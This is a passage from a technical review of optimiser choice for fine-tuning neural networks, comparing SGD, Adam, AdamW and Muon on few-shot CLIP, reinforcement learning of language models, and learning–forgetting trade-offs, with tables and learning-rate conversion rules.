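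Mrabah, Ben Ayed and Granger (2026), in *Full Fine-Tuning is not the Problem*, argue that the earlier failures came from the optimiser. They fine-tuned three versions of CLIP on eleven datasets with 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 images per class. Every run in the main comparison of Adam and SGD lasted 30 epochs and used a learning rate of 10⁻⁴.

The table gives average accuracy for the version called ViT-B/32, which scored 60.2% before fine-tuning.

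| Images per class | SGD | SGD with momentum | Adam |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67.7% | 66.2% | 8.8% |
| 2 | 70.6% | 70.5% | 9.4% |
| 4 | 73.2% | 73.4% | 11.4% |
| 8 | 75.8% | 76.4% | 24.8% |
| 16 | 79.1% | 79.2% | 35.0% |

SGD improved on the original network even with one image per class, whereas Adam made it much worse. AdamW did no better with any of three weight-decay settings. Fine-tuning the whole network with SGD also beat LoRA and several other add-ons, though each was tested in only one configuration.

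Mrabah and colleagues found that Adam's first update to the weights was 82, 126 and 213 times as long as SGD's on three datasets. They then reran Adam with its learning rate reduced once, at the start, to make its first update as long as SGD's. Across six datasets and all five numbers of images, this raised Adam's mean accuracy from 14.51% to 76.03%, compared with 74.93% for SGD. They repeated the test on four datasets with SigLIP, a similar network from Google. Adam's accuracy rose from 38.88% to 76.60%, compared with 76.28% for SGD.

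### How much of the failure is Adam's fault

The difference in length between the first updates follows directly from the two rules. Adam's first step, which moves each parameter by η, has a length of η√d, where d is the number of parameters in training. The first step of SGD has a length of η‖g‖. Dividing one by the other gives

√d / ‖g‖

and the learning rate cancels. In the CLIP runs on six datasets, d was 122.7 million, so √d is about 11,100. Ratios of 82 to 213 then correspond to gradients with lengths between about 135 and 52. At the same nominal learning rate, Adam simply takes a much longer first step on this network.

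The reduced version of Adam is ordinary Adam with a lower learning rate. The first updates differed by a factor of about 140 to 150 on average, so the correction amounts to a learning rate of about 7 × 10⁻⁷. A learning-rate sweep with one image per class on six datasets supports this interpretation.

| Learning rate | SGD, epoch 30 | SGD, epoch 300 | Adam, epoch 30 | Adam, epoch 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
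| 10⁻² | 4.2% | 8.5% | 1.4% | 1.5% |
| 10⁻³ | 61.6% | 56.4% | 0.9% | 1.2% |
| 10⁻⁴ | 78.8% | 74.0% | 4.7% | 4.8% |
| 10⁻⁵ | 79.7% | 80.1% | 64.7% | 47.3% |
| 10⁻⁶ | Not run | Not run | 79.7% | 73.3% |

SGD damages the network at a learning rate of 10⁻², and Adam does so at 10⁻⁴. At their best rates, the two optimisers perform equally well after 30 epochs. The main comparison, however, used a rate that suits SGD but is about a hundred times too high for Adam.

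On a different mix of six datasets, with 1, 4 and 16 images per class, Adam at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶ reached 76.10% and SGD at 10⁻⁴ reached 74.61%. The researchers tried seven constant learning rates for Adam in that comparison and only one for SGD, so the result does not show that Adam is the better choice.

SGD looks better after 300 epochs, having stayed at 80% with a learning rate of 10⁻⁵. At 10⁻⁴, however, it fell to 74%, close to Adam's 73% at 10⁻⁶. Judging by the length of the first step, SGD at 10⁻⁵ is comparable to Adam at about 7 × 10⁻⁸, but the long runs did not include a rate that low. It is therefore unclear whether SGD is more stable in itself or only took shorter steps.

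Mrabah and colleagues offer a different explanation, which attributes more of the problem to Adam. They argue that a few images are too small a sample for estimating Adam's v. In their first measurements, the few-shot estimate was smaller than the estimate from the full training set, so dividing by its square root made the step about three times as long.

This account has two problems. An error in v cannot affect the length of Adam's first step, which would have been the same with a million images. The error is also too small, since a factor of three cannot account for a difference of 82 to 213. When the researchers repeated the measurement with equal batch sizes for both estimates, the few-shot v with one image per class was typically 1.26 times as large as the full-data v. The resulting step was still too long, but only by a factor of 1.65. Poor estimates of v may do some harm later in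 training, but they do not explain most of the collapse.

Raising Adam's learning rate gradually to 10⁻⁴ over the first 5% of training, then holding it there, increased accuracy from 15.04% to 74.36%, almost the same as SGD's. In the smallest runs, which had only 30 updates, this warmup lasted one or two updates. Its effect is harder to explain than that of the other remedies, because later steps at the full rate could be about as long as the first step that seemed to cause the damage. The early steps evidently matter a great deal, but their length alone does not explain why such a brief warmup helps so much.

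The setup also suited SGD because, in the six-dataset experiments, the researchers trained only the weight matrices of the attention and fully connected layers and left the embeddings fixed. Kumar and colleagues had found SGD and AdamW to be about equal in this condition. Someone who trains all of CLIP, embeddings included, may get a worse result from SGD.

The collapse is still a danger in practice. Adam with a learning rate of 10⁻⁵, a common choice for fine-tuning, ended 15 points below its result at 10⁻⁶. Training for too long can also hurt. When SGD was run on one image per class from a texture dataset, the tenth step reduced the loss on those images from 0.237 to 0.185 but raised the loss on the full training set from 1.687 to 1.692. With so few images, the training loss can keep falling after the network has stopped improving, so it is worth setting aside some labelled images to decide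 when to stop.

### Reinforcement learning without Adam

In reinforcement learning, the tuning was uneven in the other direction. In *Do We Need Adam?*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2026) trained two Qwen3 models, with 1.7 and 8 billion parameters, and the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. Most runs used GRPO, an algorithm that compares each answer's reward with the average for the same problem. Some used PPO, which trains a second network, the critic, to predict the reward. The tasks were mathematics, programming and a set of puzzles that become harder as the model improves.

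The learning rate was 10⁻⁶ for AdamW and 0.1 for SGD, which is 100,000 times higher. The table shows mean scores on six tests after GRPO training on mathematics, with answers of up to about 3,000 or 8,000 tokens.

| Model and answer limit | AdamW | SGD | SGD with momentum | RMSProp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, 3,000 | 55.6 | 55.8 | 47.1 | 57.5 |
| Qwen3-8B, 8,000 | 69.5 | 70.0 | 67.3 | 71.1 |
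| Qwen3-1.7B, 3,000 | 46.0 | 48.6 | 48.9 | 46.8 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, 8,000 | 58.2 | 56.8 | 57.7 | 59.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 3,000 | 29.2 | 29.4 | 27.4 | 29.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 8,000 | 27.6 | 29.6 | 27.9 | 28.4 |

Plain SGD matched or beat AdamW in five of the six rows, but most differences are too small to mean much. Two of the tests are AIME competition papers with 30 problems each, so one problem changes the mean by more than half a point. In the one row where AdamW leads SGD, its whole advantage comes from solving three more problems on the 2024 paper.

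Momentum lowered SGD's mean score in four of the six rows. RMSProp, which is essentially Adam without momentum, had the highest score in four. The paper concludes that neither momentum nor adaptive scaling consistently helps. That is a fair reading of such noisy scores, although the table gives more reason to drop momentum than to drop scaling.

SGD had a clearer lead in programming. On four tests, Qwen3-1.7B trained with SGD had a first-attempt success rate 8.7 percentage points higher than the AdamW version. The difference shrank to 1.6 points with ten attempts per problem, so SGD mostly made the model more reliable on problems that the AdamW version could already solve sometimes.

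AdamW did slightly better than SGD in a longer run on the puzzles. After 500 steps, it led by 1.5 points on the mathematics tests when answers could be up to 16,000 tokens long, and by about one point when the limit was 8,000. With PPO, the two were about level on Qwen3-8B. On Qwen3-1.7B, SGD scored 37.4 on one set of competition problems and AdamW scored 43.4.

Mukherjee and colleagues did not tune the optimisers equally. They tried five learning rates for SGD, three for SGD with momentum and two for RMSProp, but report no such search for AdamW. A better learning rate might have improved AdamW's scores, particularly in programming.

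The learning rate matters even more here than with CLIP, because the rates that work for SGD and Adam are much further apart. SGD still learned too slowly at 0.01, worked at 0.1 and 1, and crashed at 10. It would have looked useless at a shared rate of 10⁻⁶, just as Adam did on CLIP at a shared rate of 10⁻⁴.

The evidence that SGD can work well in reinforcement learning is fairly good, since the result held across three models, two algorithms and three kinds of task. However, all of this evidence comes from one research group, and the claim that SGD outperforms AdamW has much weaker support.

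### Two measurements of Adam's components

To explain why SGD does so well, Mukherjee and colleagues compared Adam's running averages in supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. They trained Qwen3-1.7B on programming with each method, using the same AdamW settings, and examined about 430 million of its parameters at step 50.

They first measured how much √v varies between parameters. If it did not vary at all, Adam would behave like SGD with momentum. The standard deviation of √v was 5.11 × 10⁻⁶ in supervised fine-tuning and 2.29 × 10⁻⁷ in reinforcement learning, 22 times smaller. They took this as a sign that scaling each parameter's update separately matters less in reinforcement learning.

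The standard deviation of √v depends on the overall size of the gradients, but Adam's steps don't, so the relevant quantity is the spread relative to the average. Suppose √v is 2 for one parameter and 6 for another. If all gradients become 20 times smaller, these values become 0.1 and 0.3. Their standard deviation also becomes 20 times smaller, but the second value is still three times the first, and Adam takes the same steps as before.

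Another measurement in the same paper shows a large relative spread. AdamW's effective learning rate for a parameter, η / (√v + ε), ranged from about 0.1 to 100 in a reinforcement learning run, with most values between 1 and 10. The top of this range is the highest value that ε allows at these settings. AdamW was therefore still scaling updates very differently across parameters, and SGD did well without this. The scores are better evidence than the standard deviations that parameters don't need separate scaling here.

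The second measurement was the cosine similarity between Adam's accumulated momentum and the next gradient, which is 1 for vectors in the same direction and 0 for perpendicular ones. It was 0.997 in supervised fine-tuning and −0.007 in reinforcement learning, so past gradients gave almost no indication of the next one in reinforcement learning. Mukherjee and colleagues attribute this to the changing data, since the model trains on its own answers, which change as it learns.

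Batch noise could produce the same result. Two gradients with hundreds of millions of entries are almost perpendicular if they consist mostly of independent noise, even when the data and the loss never change. To separate the two causes, one could freeze the model, compute gradients from several fresh batches of its answers and compare their directions. A cosine near zero would then point to noise, because the model had not changed between batches. The existing measurement shows that momentum had little consistent direction to accumulate at one step of one programming run, but it doesn't identify the cause.

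### Sparse changes and low-precision rounding

SGD also appeared to leave nearly all of the model's weights unchanged. Mukherjee and colleagues counted a weight as changed if its values before and after training differed by more than 10⁻⁵.

| Training run | AdamW, weights changed | SGD, weights changed |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, mathematics | 8.7% | 0.01% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, mathematics | 8.9% | 0.06% |
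| Qwen3-1.7B, programming | 8.0% | 0.06% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, puzzles | 13.3% | 0.16% |

Other SGD runs changed up to 0.46% of the weights. The changes were spread over all layers. In PPO, the critic changed more than the language model. For Qwen3-8B, SGD changed 8% of the critic's weights and AdamW changed about 61%.

The models used bfloat16, a 16-bit number format with a precision of two to three decimal digits. Neighbouring bfloat16 numbers are about 0.00012 apart near 0.02, a plausible size for a weight in a language model. A weight that starts on one of these numbers has to move by about 0.00006 before its rounded value changes.

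A rough calculation shows how much this matters. The programming run made about 195 updates (25,000 problems, two epochs, batches of 256). Most of AdamW's effective learning rates were between 1 and 10 at η = 10⁻⁶, so typical gradients were between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁶. With a learning rate of 0.1, SGD moves a weight with a typical gradient by 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ per step. Even if all 195 steps went in the same direction, they would total at most 0.00002, too little to change the rounded value of a weight near 0.02. AdamW's steps are up to 10⁻⁶ long, so about 60 full-length steps in the same direction are enough.

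Rounding therefore probably accounts for much of the sparsity, and the researchers name it as one of two causes. The other is that, unlike AdamW, SGD does not enlarge small updates. Their results with other optimisers support this. SGD with momentum changed as few weights as plain SGD, while RMSProp, which shares Adam's scaling, changed about 13.5%.

It is less clear whether rounding erased the small updates or only hid them. The paper says rounding suppresses updates when the optimiser applies them, but its memory calculation includes a 32-bit copy of every weight. An optimiser that updates such a copy keeps small changes, which accumulate until they are large enough to show in the 16-bit version. Comparing the 32-bit copies before and after training would settle this, and could show that SGD changed far more than 0.06% of the weights.

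For someone who runs the model in bfloat16, the sparsity is real in practice, because changes that disappear in rounding cannot affect the model's answers. The improvement must therefore come from the weights whose rounded values changed. The count missed some of these. For weights smaller than about 0.002, neighbouring bfloat16 numbers are less than 10⁻⁵ apart, so a rounded value can change by less than the threshold. The result is good evidence that small, scattered changes can be enough for reinforcement learning, but it does not show that the other weights received no gradient.

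### Choices by situation

None of the four comparisons covers supervised fine-tuning of a large language model, which is probably the case most readers have in mind. The evidence for using AdamW there is indirect. For example, SGD with momentum progressed more slowly when Zhang, Chen and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2. The 0.997 similarity between momentum and gradient also suggests that momentum helps more in supervised fine-tuning than in reinforcement learning. Muon is worth including in the comparison if the model was pretrained with it.

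The table ranks optimisers only by how well they learn the new task. If two tie, the choice may depend on how they affect the model's existing abilities. Each optimiser also needs its own learning rate, because the best rates for SGD and Adam differed by a factor of about 10 to 100 on CLIP and about 100,000 in reinforcement learning.

| Situation | Reasonable choice | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
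| Supervised fine-tuning of a language model | AdamW; also try Muon if the developer pretrained the model with it | Indirect for AdamW over SGD; mixed on switching between AdamW and Muon |
| Text classification with a small pretrained network | Adam, AdamW or Nadam, tuning only the learning rate | Good that these three tie; weak against plain SGD, whose learning-rate search stopped too low |
| Vision Transformer or ConvNeXt with plenty of labelled images | AdamW, or SGD with the embedding layer frozen if memory is short | Fairly good: five such networks, five datasets and six learning rates, though from 2022 |
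| ResNet pretrained with SGD | SGD with momentum | Moderate: two networks, on which AdamW did about equally well |
| CLIP with 1 to 16 images per class | SGD at 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ or Adam near 10⁻⁶, with embeddings frozen and an early stop | Strong that Adam fails at 10⁻⁴; weak that either is better after tuning |
| Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards | AdamW by default; SGD with its own learning-rate search if memory is short | Moderate that SGD can match AdamW; weak that it beats AdamW, which had no reported search |

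## Choosing an optimiser that preserves pretrained abilities

It is harder to compare optimisers by how much they damage a network's older abilities than by scores on the new task, because with almost any optimiser, the network forgets less if it also learns less.

### Learning–forgetting frontiers

Researchers usually measure learning by the loss on held-out examples of the new task, and forgetting by the loss on held-out text like the pretraining data. A higher learning rate generally lowers the first loss and raises the second, up to the point where training becomes unstable. Suppose optimisers A and B give these results:

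| Learning rate | A, new task | A, old text | B, new task | B, old text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1.30 | 3.03 | 1.35 | 3.06 |
| Middle | 1.20 | 3.08 | 1.20 | 3.12 |
| High | 1.10 | 3.20 | 1.24 | 3.25 |

An optimiser's learning–forgetting frontier is the set of runs left after removing any that are worse than another of its runs on both losses. This excludes B's run at the high rate, which is worse than its middle run on both. A has the better frontier here, because for each of B's runs it has one that is better on at least one loss and no worse on the other. At the middle rate, for example, A learns as much as B and forgets less. Someone who keeps only the run that learned most from each optimiser would miss this, because they would compare A at the high rate with B at the middle rate and conclude that B learns less and forgets less.

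To draw a frontier, one sweeps the learning rate from values that barely change the network to values past the best one for the new task, saves checkpoints during each run, and measures both losses at every checkpoint. Liu and colleagues did this with a checkpoint every 200 to 500 steps. Such checkpoints take little extra compute, but their losses may be slightly worse than those of a shorter run that lowered its learning rate to zero, because the rate is still high when they are saved.

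The way we compare fine-tuning methods can reverse the conclusion about which one forgets less. Biderman and colleagues reported in 2024 that LoRA learns less and forgets less than full fine-tuning. Liu and colleagues reproduced this result when they kept only the best learning rate for each method. But when they compared the full trade-off between learning and forgetting on GPT-2, they found that for every LoRA checkpoint, there was a full fine-tuning checkpoint that forgot less and learned at least as much.

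### Estimating forgetting from curvature

For a small change Δθ from the pretrained weights θ₀, the old loss is approximately

L(θ₀ + Δθ) ≈ L(θ₀) + g·Δθ + ½ΔθᵀHΔθ

where g and H are the gradient and Hessian of the old loss at θ₀. Pretraining has brought g close to zero, so forgetting is approximately ½ΔθᵀHΔθ, which extends the earlier one-parameter estimate to many directions. With H = diag(100, 1), a move of 0.1 in the sharp direction costs ½ × 100 × 0.1² = 0.5, and the same move in the flat direction costs 0.005.

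The shortest route to a given improvement may therefore not be the one that forgets least. Suppose the new task's loss has slopes of 10 in the sharp direction and 1 in the flat one, and training has to lower it by 0.1. If the slopes stay constant over such a small move, the options are:

| Rule | Move, sharp direction | Move, flat direction | Distance | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | 0.0099 | 0.00099 | 0.010 | 0.0049 |
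| Sign descent | 0.0091 | 0.0091 | 0.013 | 0.0042 |
| Least possible forgetting | 0.005 | 0.05 | 0.050 | 0.0025 |

The best move is five times as long as gradient descent's and causes half the forgetting. With the two slopes swapped, gradient descent causes only about 0.0001 of forgetting, while sign descent still causes 0.0042. Neither rule causes less forgetting in general. Gradient descent causes more when the new task's gradient is largest in directions to which the old loss is sensitive, and less when it is largest elsewhere.

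An experiment in *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* suggests that distance from the pretrained weights is a poor guide to forgetting in real networks too. The experiment used LoRA to fine-tune Llama 2 7B, an Adam-pretrained model, on mathematics with either Adam or Muon. Both versions scored about 59.6% on the new task. Muon left the weights closer to their pretrained values by cosine distance, but average accuracy on five common-sense tests fell slightly further with Muon, from 63.5% to 56.9%, than with Adam, which reached 57.7%.

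### Fine-tuning with the pretraining optimiser

Liu and colleagues pretrained two copies of GPT-2 small on 8 billion tokens, one with AdamW and the other with Muon. They then fine-tuned each copy with both optimisers on mathematics, instruction following and programming. In all six combinations of network and task, fine-tuning with the pretraining optimiser gave the better trade-off between learning the new task and keeping pretrained abilities. They call this optimiser–model consistency.

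They also fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on mathematics, measuring benchmark accuracy instead of the two losses. AdamW again had a better frontier than Muon, the other full fine-tuning optimisers and LoRA. This experiment tests only half of the claim, because they had no suitably sized model pretrained with Muon.

*Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* reports a similar result for full fine-tuning of Llama 2 7B. The model learned less mathematics with Muon than with Adam (57.4% against 61.7%) and also forgot more, scoring 55.4% on the common-sense tests against 56.8% with Adam. These scores are averages over three runs at the learning rate that worked best for the new task, and the paper does not compare the frontiers between learning and forgetting. However, more learning can't explain the greater forgetting with Muon, because the model also learned less.

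### An explanation through activations

Liu and colleagues explain the pattern by applying the curvature estimate to one layer at a time. A linear layer with weights W turns an input x into Wx. After several approximations of the Hessian, they estimate forgetting as proportional to

½E‖ΔW x‖²

where E is the average over the layer's inputs on pretraining data. In other words, a change to the layer does harm only as far as it alters the layer's output on old inputs.

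How much an update alters that output depends on how x is spread across its entries. Suppose an Adam-like update changes each of the four weights leading to one output by c. For the input (1, 0, 0, 0), the output changes by c. For (½, ½, ½, ½), which has the same Euclidean length, it can change by 2c, which means four times the forgetting. With 4,096 inputs, there can be up to 4,096 times the forgetting. Adam-like updates are therefore safer when activations are sparse, meaning that a few entries hold most of the total. For a Muon update, the limit on the change depends only on the input's Euclidean length, so it is the same for both inputs.

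AdamW-pretrained networks had sparser activations than Muon-pretrained ones, especially at the layers' inputs. Liu and colleagues also pretrained networks with two other optimisers, derived from different norms. Inputs were consistently sparser when the optimiser's norm measured them by the sum of their absolute values, as Adam's does.

Their theorem says that an optimiser with the same input norm as the pretraining optimiser has the best trade-off, up to a constant factor. For an AdamW-pretrained model, this would include sign descent as well as AdamW. The proof needs four assumptions:

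- The layer formula above describes forgetting.
- The update and the old inputs line up, so that the output changes by nearly as much as their norms allow.
- The new task's loss falls in a straight line as the weights change.
- Pretraining makes the activations as small as possible in the optimiser's own norm, relative to other norms.

The last assumption is the most doubtful. For AdamW, it requires a fixed number of entries to dominate each input however wide the layer is, but the measurements show only that AdamW's activations are sparser than Muon's. The third assumption is also questionable for runs of up to 6,100 steps. The theorem is best read as an account of why matching the pretraining optimiser could help. It predicts that Muon should suit Muon-pretrained models just as AdamW suits AdamW-pretrained ones.

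### Muon-pretrained models and the amount of pretraining data

The symmetry did not hold in a much larger set of experiments, reported in *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap* (Li, Gai and colleagues, 2026). These comprised nearly 600 pretraining runs on models with 30 to 600 million parameters, followed by 29,000 fine-tuning runs. The comparison of fine-tuning optimisers used models with 60 million parameters and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. On AdamW-pretrained models, AdamW had the better frontier at every amount of pretraining data. On Muon-pretrained models, the two frontiers were close and neither optimiser was consistently ahead.

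The evidence for fine-tuning an AdamW-pretrained model with AdamW is good, since three groups of researchers agree on it. For a Muon-pretrained model, the evidence conflicts. Liu and colleagues tested three tasks with one amount of pretraining data, while Li and colleagues tested one task with many amounts, and all of these models were much smaller than today's. Someone fine-tuning a Muon-pretrained model should sweep both optimisers.

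Li and colleagues also compared Muon and AdamW as pretraining optimisers for models that would later be fine-tuned. Muon reached a lower pretraining loss at every model size and every amount of data. Its models also had the better frontier after fine-tuning when pretraining data was limited, but the AdamW-pretrained models did better with enough data. The table gives the smallest number of pretraining tokens per parameter at which AdamW was ahead.

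| Parameters | Alpaca (instructions) | GSM8K (mathematics) | MusicPile (music) | StackMathQA (mathematics) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 million | 160 | 80 | 640 | 320 |
| 60 million | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| 100 million | 80 | 40 | 80 | 40 |
| 300 million | 40 | 10 | 40 | 20 |
| 600 million | 20 | 5 | 10 | 10 |

These crossovers may explain a puzzling result from Liu and colleagues. When they used one optimiser throughout, Muon was clearly better than AdamW on instructions, slightly better on programming and slightly worse on mathematics. They suggest that networks trained with Muon memorise the data before learning its patterns. To test this, they trained networks on text in which half the passages had their tokens shuffled, so that only memorisation could help predict them. Networks trained with Muon predicted the next token of a shuffled passage correctly 65% of the time, compared with 56%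 for AdamW, while AdamW did slightly better on intact text. But the amount of pretraining data could produce the same pattern across tasks. Their GPT-2 had about 65 pretraining tokens per parameter. In the row for 100 million parameters, the closest in size, that is below the crossover for instructions and above both crossovers for mathematics.

The reversal seems to come partly from how sensitive the pretrained weights are to any change. Li and colleagues added random noise to the weights, scaled to the size of each matrix, and measured the rise in pretraining loss. AdamW-pretrained models tolerated more noise than Muon-pretrained models in all 36 combinations of model size and data, typically about 1.4 times as much. Muon's disadvantage grew with the amount of pretraining data, until it outweighed Muon's lower starting loss.

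They trace this sensitivity to the network's output scores. Their margin-to-spread ratio is the correct token's score minus the average score of the wrong tokens, divided by the standard deviation of the wrong tokens' scores. A prediction with a high ratio is harder to change. Muon's models had the higher ratio with little data, and AdamW's had the higher ratio with a lot. The mathematical support is weaker. Li and colleagues proved a similar shift for one training step in a simple memory model, but the proof compares Muon with gradient descent, not AdamW. When they replaced gradient descent with sign descent, which matches Adam's first step, Muon stayed ahead at every amount of data they tried.

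The table compares pretrained models, so it is relevant to choosing a base model but is not a reason to avoid Muon when fine-tuning an existing one. The crossover falls as models grow, which suggests that large Muon-pretrained models may forget more, but nobody has run this comparison above 600 million parameters.

### Does SGD forget more?

Liu and colleagues found that GPT-2 learned the new tasks reasonably well with SGD but forgot much more than with AdamW or Muon for the same amount learned. Their version of SGD is unusual because it uses momentum and rescales each layer's update to a fixed length, so the typical weight changes by 0.2η however small the gradient is. The result concerns the direction of SGD's steps within each layer and does not cover plain SGD, whose steps shrink with the gradient.

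A more ordinary SGD with momentum did better in *Sharpness-Aware Orthogonalized Momentum Algorithms* (Geetika, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026). They fine-tuned GPT-2 small and the 70-million-parameter Pythia for 64 steps on each of four datasets. For each optimiser, they swept the learning rate and chose the run that forgot least among those that reached a common loss on the new data.

| Model | Optimiser | Old-text loss before | Old-text loss after | Rise |
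|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | AdamW | 3.142 | 3.304 | 0.162 |
| GPT-2 small | Muon | 3.144 | 3.409 | 0.265 |
| GPT-2 small | SGD with momentum | 3.185 | 3.310 | 0.125 |
| Pythia-70M | AdamW | 3.528 | 3.811 | 0.283 |
| Pythia-70M | Muon | 3.515 | 4.111 | 0.596 |
| Pythia-70M | SGD with momentum | 3.631 | 3.783 | 0.152 |

Muon forgot 1.6 times as much as AdamW on GPT-2 and 2.1 times as much on Pythia. Geetika and colleagues attribute part of this to a mismatch between the pretraining and fine-tuning optimisers, stating that every run started from the same AdamW-pretrained model. But the starting losses in their tables differ, and the captions describe models pretrained with different optimisers. If the captions are right, Muon forgot more even on models pretrained with Muon, which makes mismatch a less convincing explanation.

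SGD's loss rose least, but Geetika and colleagues don't consider that rise comparable with the others because SGD started from a weaker model. The losses after fine-tuning are more informative. SGD's final loss was level with AdamW's on GPT-2 and slightly lower on Pythia, despite its worse start. These results give no sign that SGD forgets more than AdamW, at least in short runs and at a new-task loss that every optimiser could reach.

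SGD also stayed close to the pretrained network in the few-shot CLIP experiments, but Mrabah and colleagues gave it the same learning rate as Adam, which made Adam's first step about a hundred times longer. Liu and colleagues compared optimisers at the same amount of learning and fixed the length of SGD's steps. This removed the advantage SGD got from taking shorter steps, so only the direction of the steps differed.

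SGD's update direction might be bad for a language model because a layer's gradient on one example is the product of its input x and the slopes at its output. SGD therefore changes the layer most along the input directions that are strongest in the new data. If the old text relies on the same directions, changes there also do the most harm, as in the example with slopes of 10 and 1. AdamW and Muon spread the change more evenly. This explanation is untested, but one could check it by measuring ‖ΔW x‖² on old text for each optimiser's update, at the same new-task loss.

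### Reducing forgetting with any optimiser

Two additions to fine-tuning reduced forgetting in the experiments by Li and colleagues, for AdamW- and Muon-pretrained models alike. Replay replaces some of the fine-tuning data, in their case 10% to 30%, with text like the pretraining data. Elastic weight consolidation adds a penalty to the new task's loss:

(λ/2) Σ Fₖ(θₖ − θ₀ₖ)²

Here θ₀ₖ is the pretrained value of parameter k, and Fₖ is the average of its squared gradient on old text. The penalty is the curvature estimate of forgetting, with F in place of the Hessian's diagonal, so it restricts a parameter's movement more where the old loss curves more sharply. Both methods need some text that resembles the pretraining data, and the penalty also needs memory for F and θ₀.

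Once the frontier between new-task loss and forgetting is known, someone still has to choose how much forgetting to accept. Li and colleagues, for example, compared models at a new-task loss 10% above the lowest reached, giving up some learning to forget less. Loss on general text may not reveal damage to a particular skill, so anyone who needs the model to keep programming well, or to keep refusing harmful requests, has to test that separately at each checkpoint being considered.

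## Setting learning rate, batch size and memory when the optimiser changes

Most published fine-tuning recipes are tuned for AdamW. Anyone who runs one with another optimiser has to choose a new learning rate and weight decay, and may want a different batch size. The calculations used to choose these settings also help in judging whether a published comparison of optimisers is fair.

### Converting the learning rate

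A sensible first guess for SGD is the learning rate that makes its first step as long as AdamW's. With d trained parameters, setting η_SGD·‖g‖ equal to η_Adam·√d gives

η_SGD ≈ η_Adam · √d / ‖g‖

For a model with a billion parameters (d = 10⁹), √d is about 31,600. If AdamW's learning rate was 10⁻⁵ and the gradient has a length of 1, SGD needs a learning rate of about 0.32 to match AdamW's step length.

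To find ‖g‖, one can run the pretrained network on a few batches and average the gradient lengths. The batches should be the size planned for training, because smaller batches give noisier and therefore longer gradients. If the script clips the gradient to length 1 and the measured length is 5, the formula should use 1. The learning rate should be lower with PyTorch's momentum, because a coefficient of 0.9 makes steps up to ten times longer, and about 2.3 times longer even when the gradients are independent noise.

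The formula does reasonably well on the CLIP experiments, converting Adam's best rate of 10⁻⁶ into about 1.5 × 10⁻⁴ for SGD. SGD did best at 10⁻⁵ and almost as well at 10⁻⁴. For an eight-billion-parameter model with AdamW at 10⁻⁶, the formula gives 0.09 if the gradient's length is 1 and 0.9 if it is 0.1. Mukherjee and colleagues found that SGD worked at both 0.1 and 1 on a model of that size. But they had to lower SGD's rate to 0.01 to train the 1.7-billion-parameter model with PPO, although AdamW's rate stayed the same.

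### Why the converted rate is only a starting point

Matching the size of AdamW's first step to SGD's does not make their later steps match. AdamW's steps become shorter as its momentum averages out gradient noise, whereas SGD's scale with the size of the gradient.

The formula also matches only the total length of the update, and SGD may distribute that length badly between layers. In the billion-parameter example, AdamW's first step changes a 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix by a length of 0.041. To match that, SGD needs a rate of 4.1 if the matrix's own gradient has a length of 0.01, and 0.08 if the gradient has a length of 0.5. A shared rate of 0.32 is 13 times too low for the smaller gradient and four times too high for the larger one.

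*Disentangling Adaptive Gradient Methods from Learning Rates* (2020) used grafting, which combines the direction of one optimiser's step with the length of another's. SGD could train a Transformer when each layer's step length came from an optimiser that already worked. Taking a single length for the whole network failed, even with a tuned multiplier. *A Distributed Data-Parallel PyTorch Implementation of the Distributed Shampoo Optimizer* (2023) uses layer-wise grafting to reuse an existing learning rate schedule with Shampoo, an optimiser that preconditions whole weight matrices.

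SGD may also be unstable at the converted rate. In *Revisiting the Adam-SGD Gap in LLM Pre-Training*, Glentis, Li and colleagues (2026) pretrained a 130-million-parameter model using either Adam or SGD with momentum. SGD diverged at rates above 0.5, although its updates at 0.5 were still about a hundred times smaller than Adam's. The researchers attributed this to sudden spikes in the gradients of individual layers and very uneven gradients between tokens in the output layer. Clipping to address both problems let SGD run at rates of 100 to 300. On a seven-billion-parameter model, it reduced the loss gap to Adam from more than 50% to about 2.3%. Their momentum is a weighted average of gradients, so the equivalent rates in PyTorch are ten times lower.

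Clipping parts of the gradient separately changes its direction as well as its length, so the result is compatible with Srećković and colleagues' finding that SGD's problems at large batch sizes come mostly from the direction of its updates.

The converted rate can be the centre of a sweep with values about three times apart, such as 0.03, 0.1, 0.3, 1 and 3. If the best result is at either end, the sweep has to continue in that direction. The sweep matters for theory too, because one of the disputes over safety results discussed later depended on SGD's learning rate. Moving from AdamW to Muon is simpler because, with Moonshot's scaling option, Muon changes a typical weight by about as much as AdamW does. AdamW's rate is therefore a good centre for the sweep.

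Weight decay needs converting as well, because each step shrinks the weights by a fraction ηλ. With λ = 0.1, AdamW at a learning rate of 10⁻⁵ shrinks them by one part in a million per step. SGD at 0.32 shrinks them by 3.2%, so after 80 steps decay alone would reduce them to 7% of their original size, which would destroy a pretrained network. To match AdamW's decay per step, SGD needs a λ of about 3 × 10⁻⁶. In a short run, one can set λ to zero.

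### Small batches and the half-life rule

Batch size affects how much the choice of optimiser matters. In *Small Batch Size Training for Language Models*, Marek, Lotfi and colleagues (2025) trained a 30-million-parameter model on 600 million tokens with SGD without momentum, Adam, Adafactor and Muon. They used batches of 1, 4, 16, 64, 256, 1,024 and 4,096 sequences of 512 tokens. Training took about 1.2 million steps at the smallest batch size and 286 at the largest. For every batch size, they searched jointly over the learning rate and the averaging coefficients.

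Marek and colleagues found that all four optimisers did best at the smallest batch size, where their losses were similar. As the batch grew, every optimiser got worse and the differences between them widened. Small batches also made tuning easier. At a batch size of 1, Adam's loss was close to its best over the whole range of learning rates, β₁ and β₂ that they tried, whereas at large batch sizes it rose sharply away from the best settings. They suggest that large batches require long steps because training takes fewer steps, and that a long step relies on the gradient remaining informative far from where it was computed.

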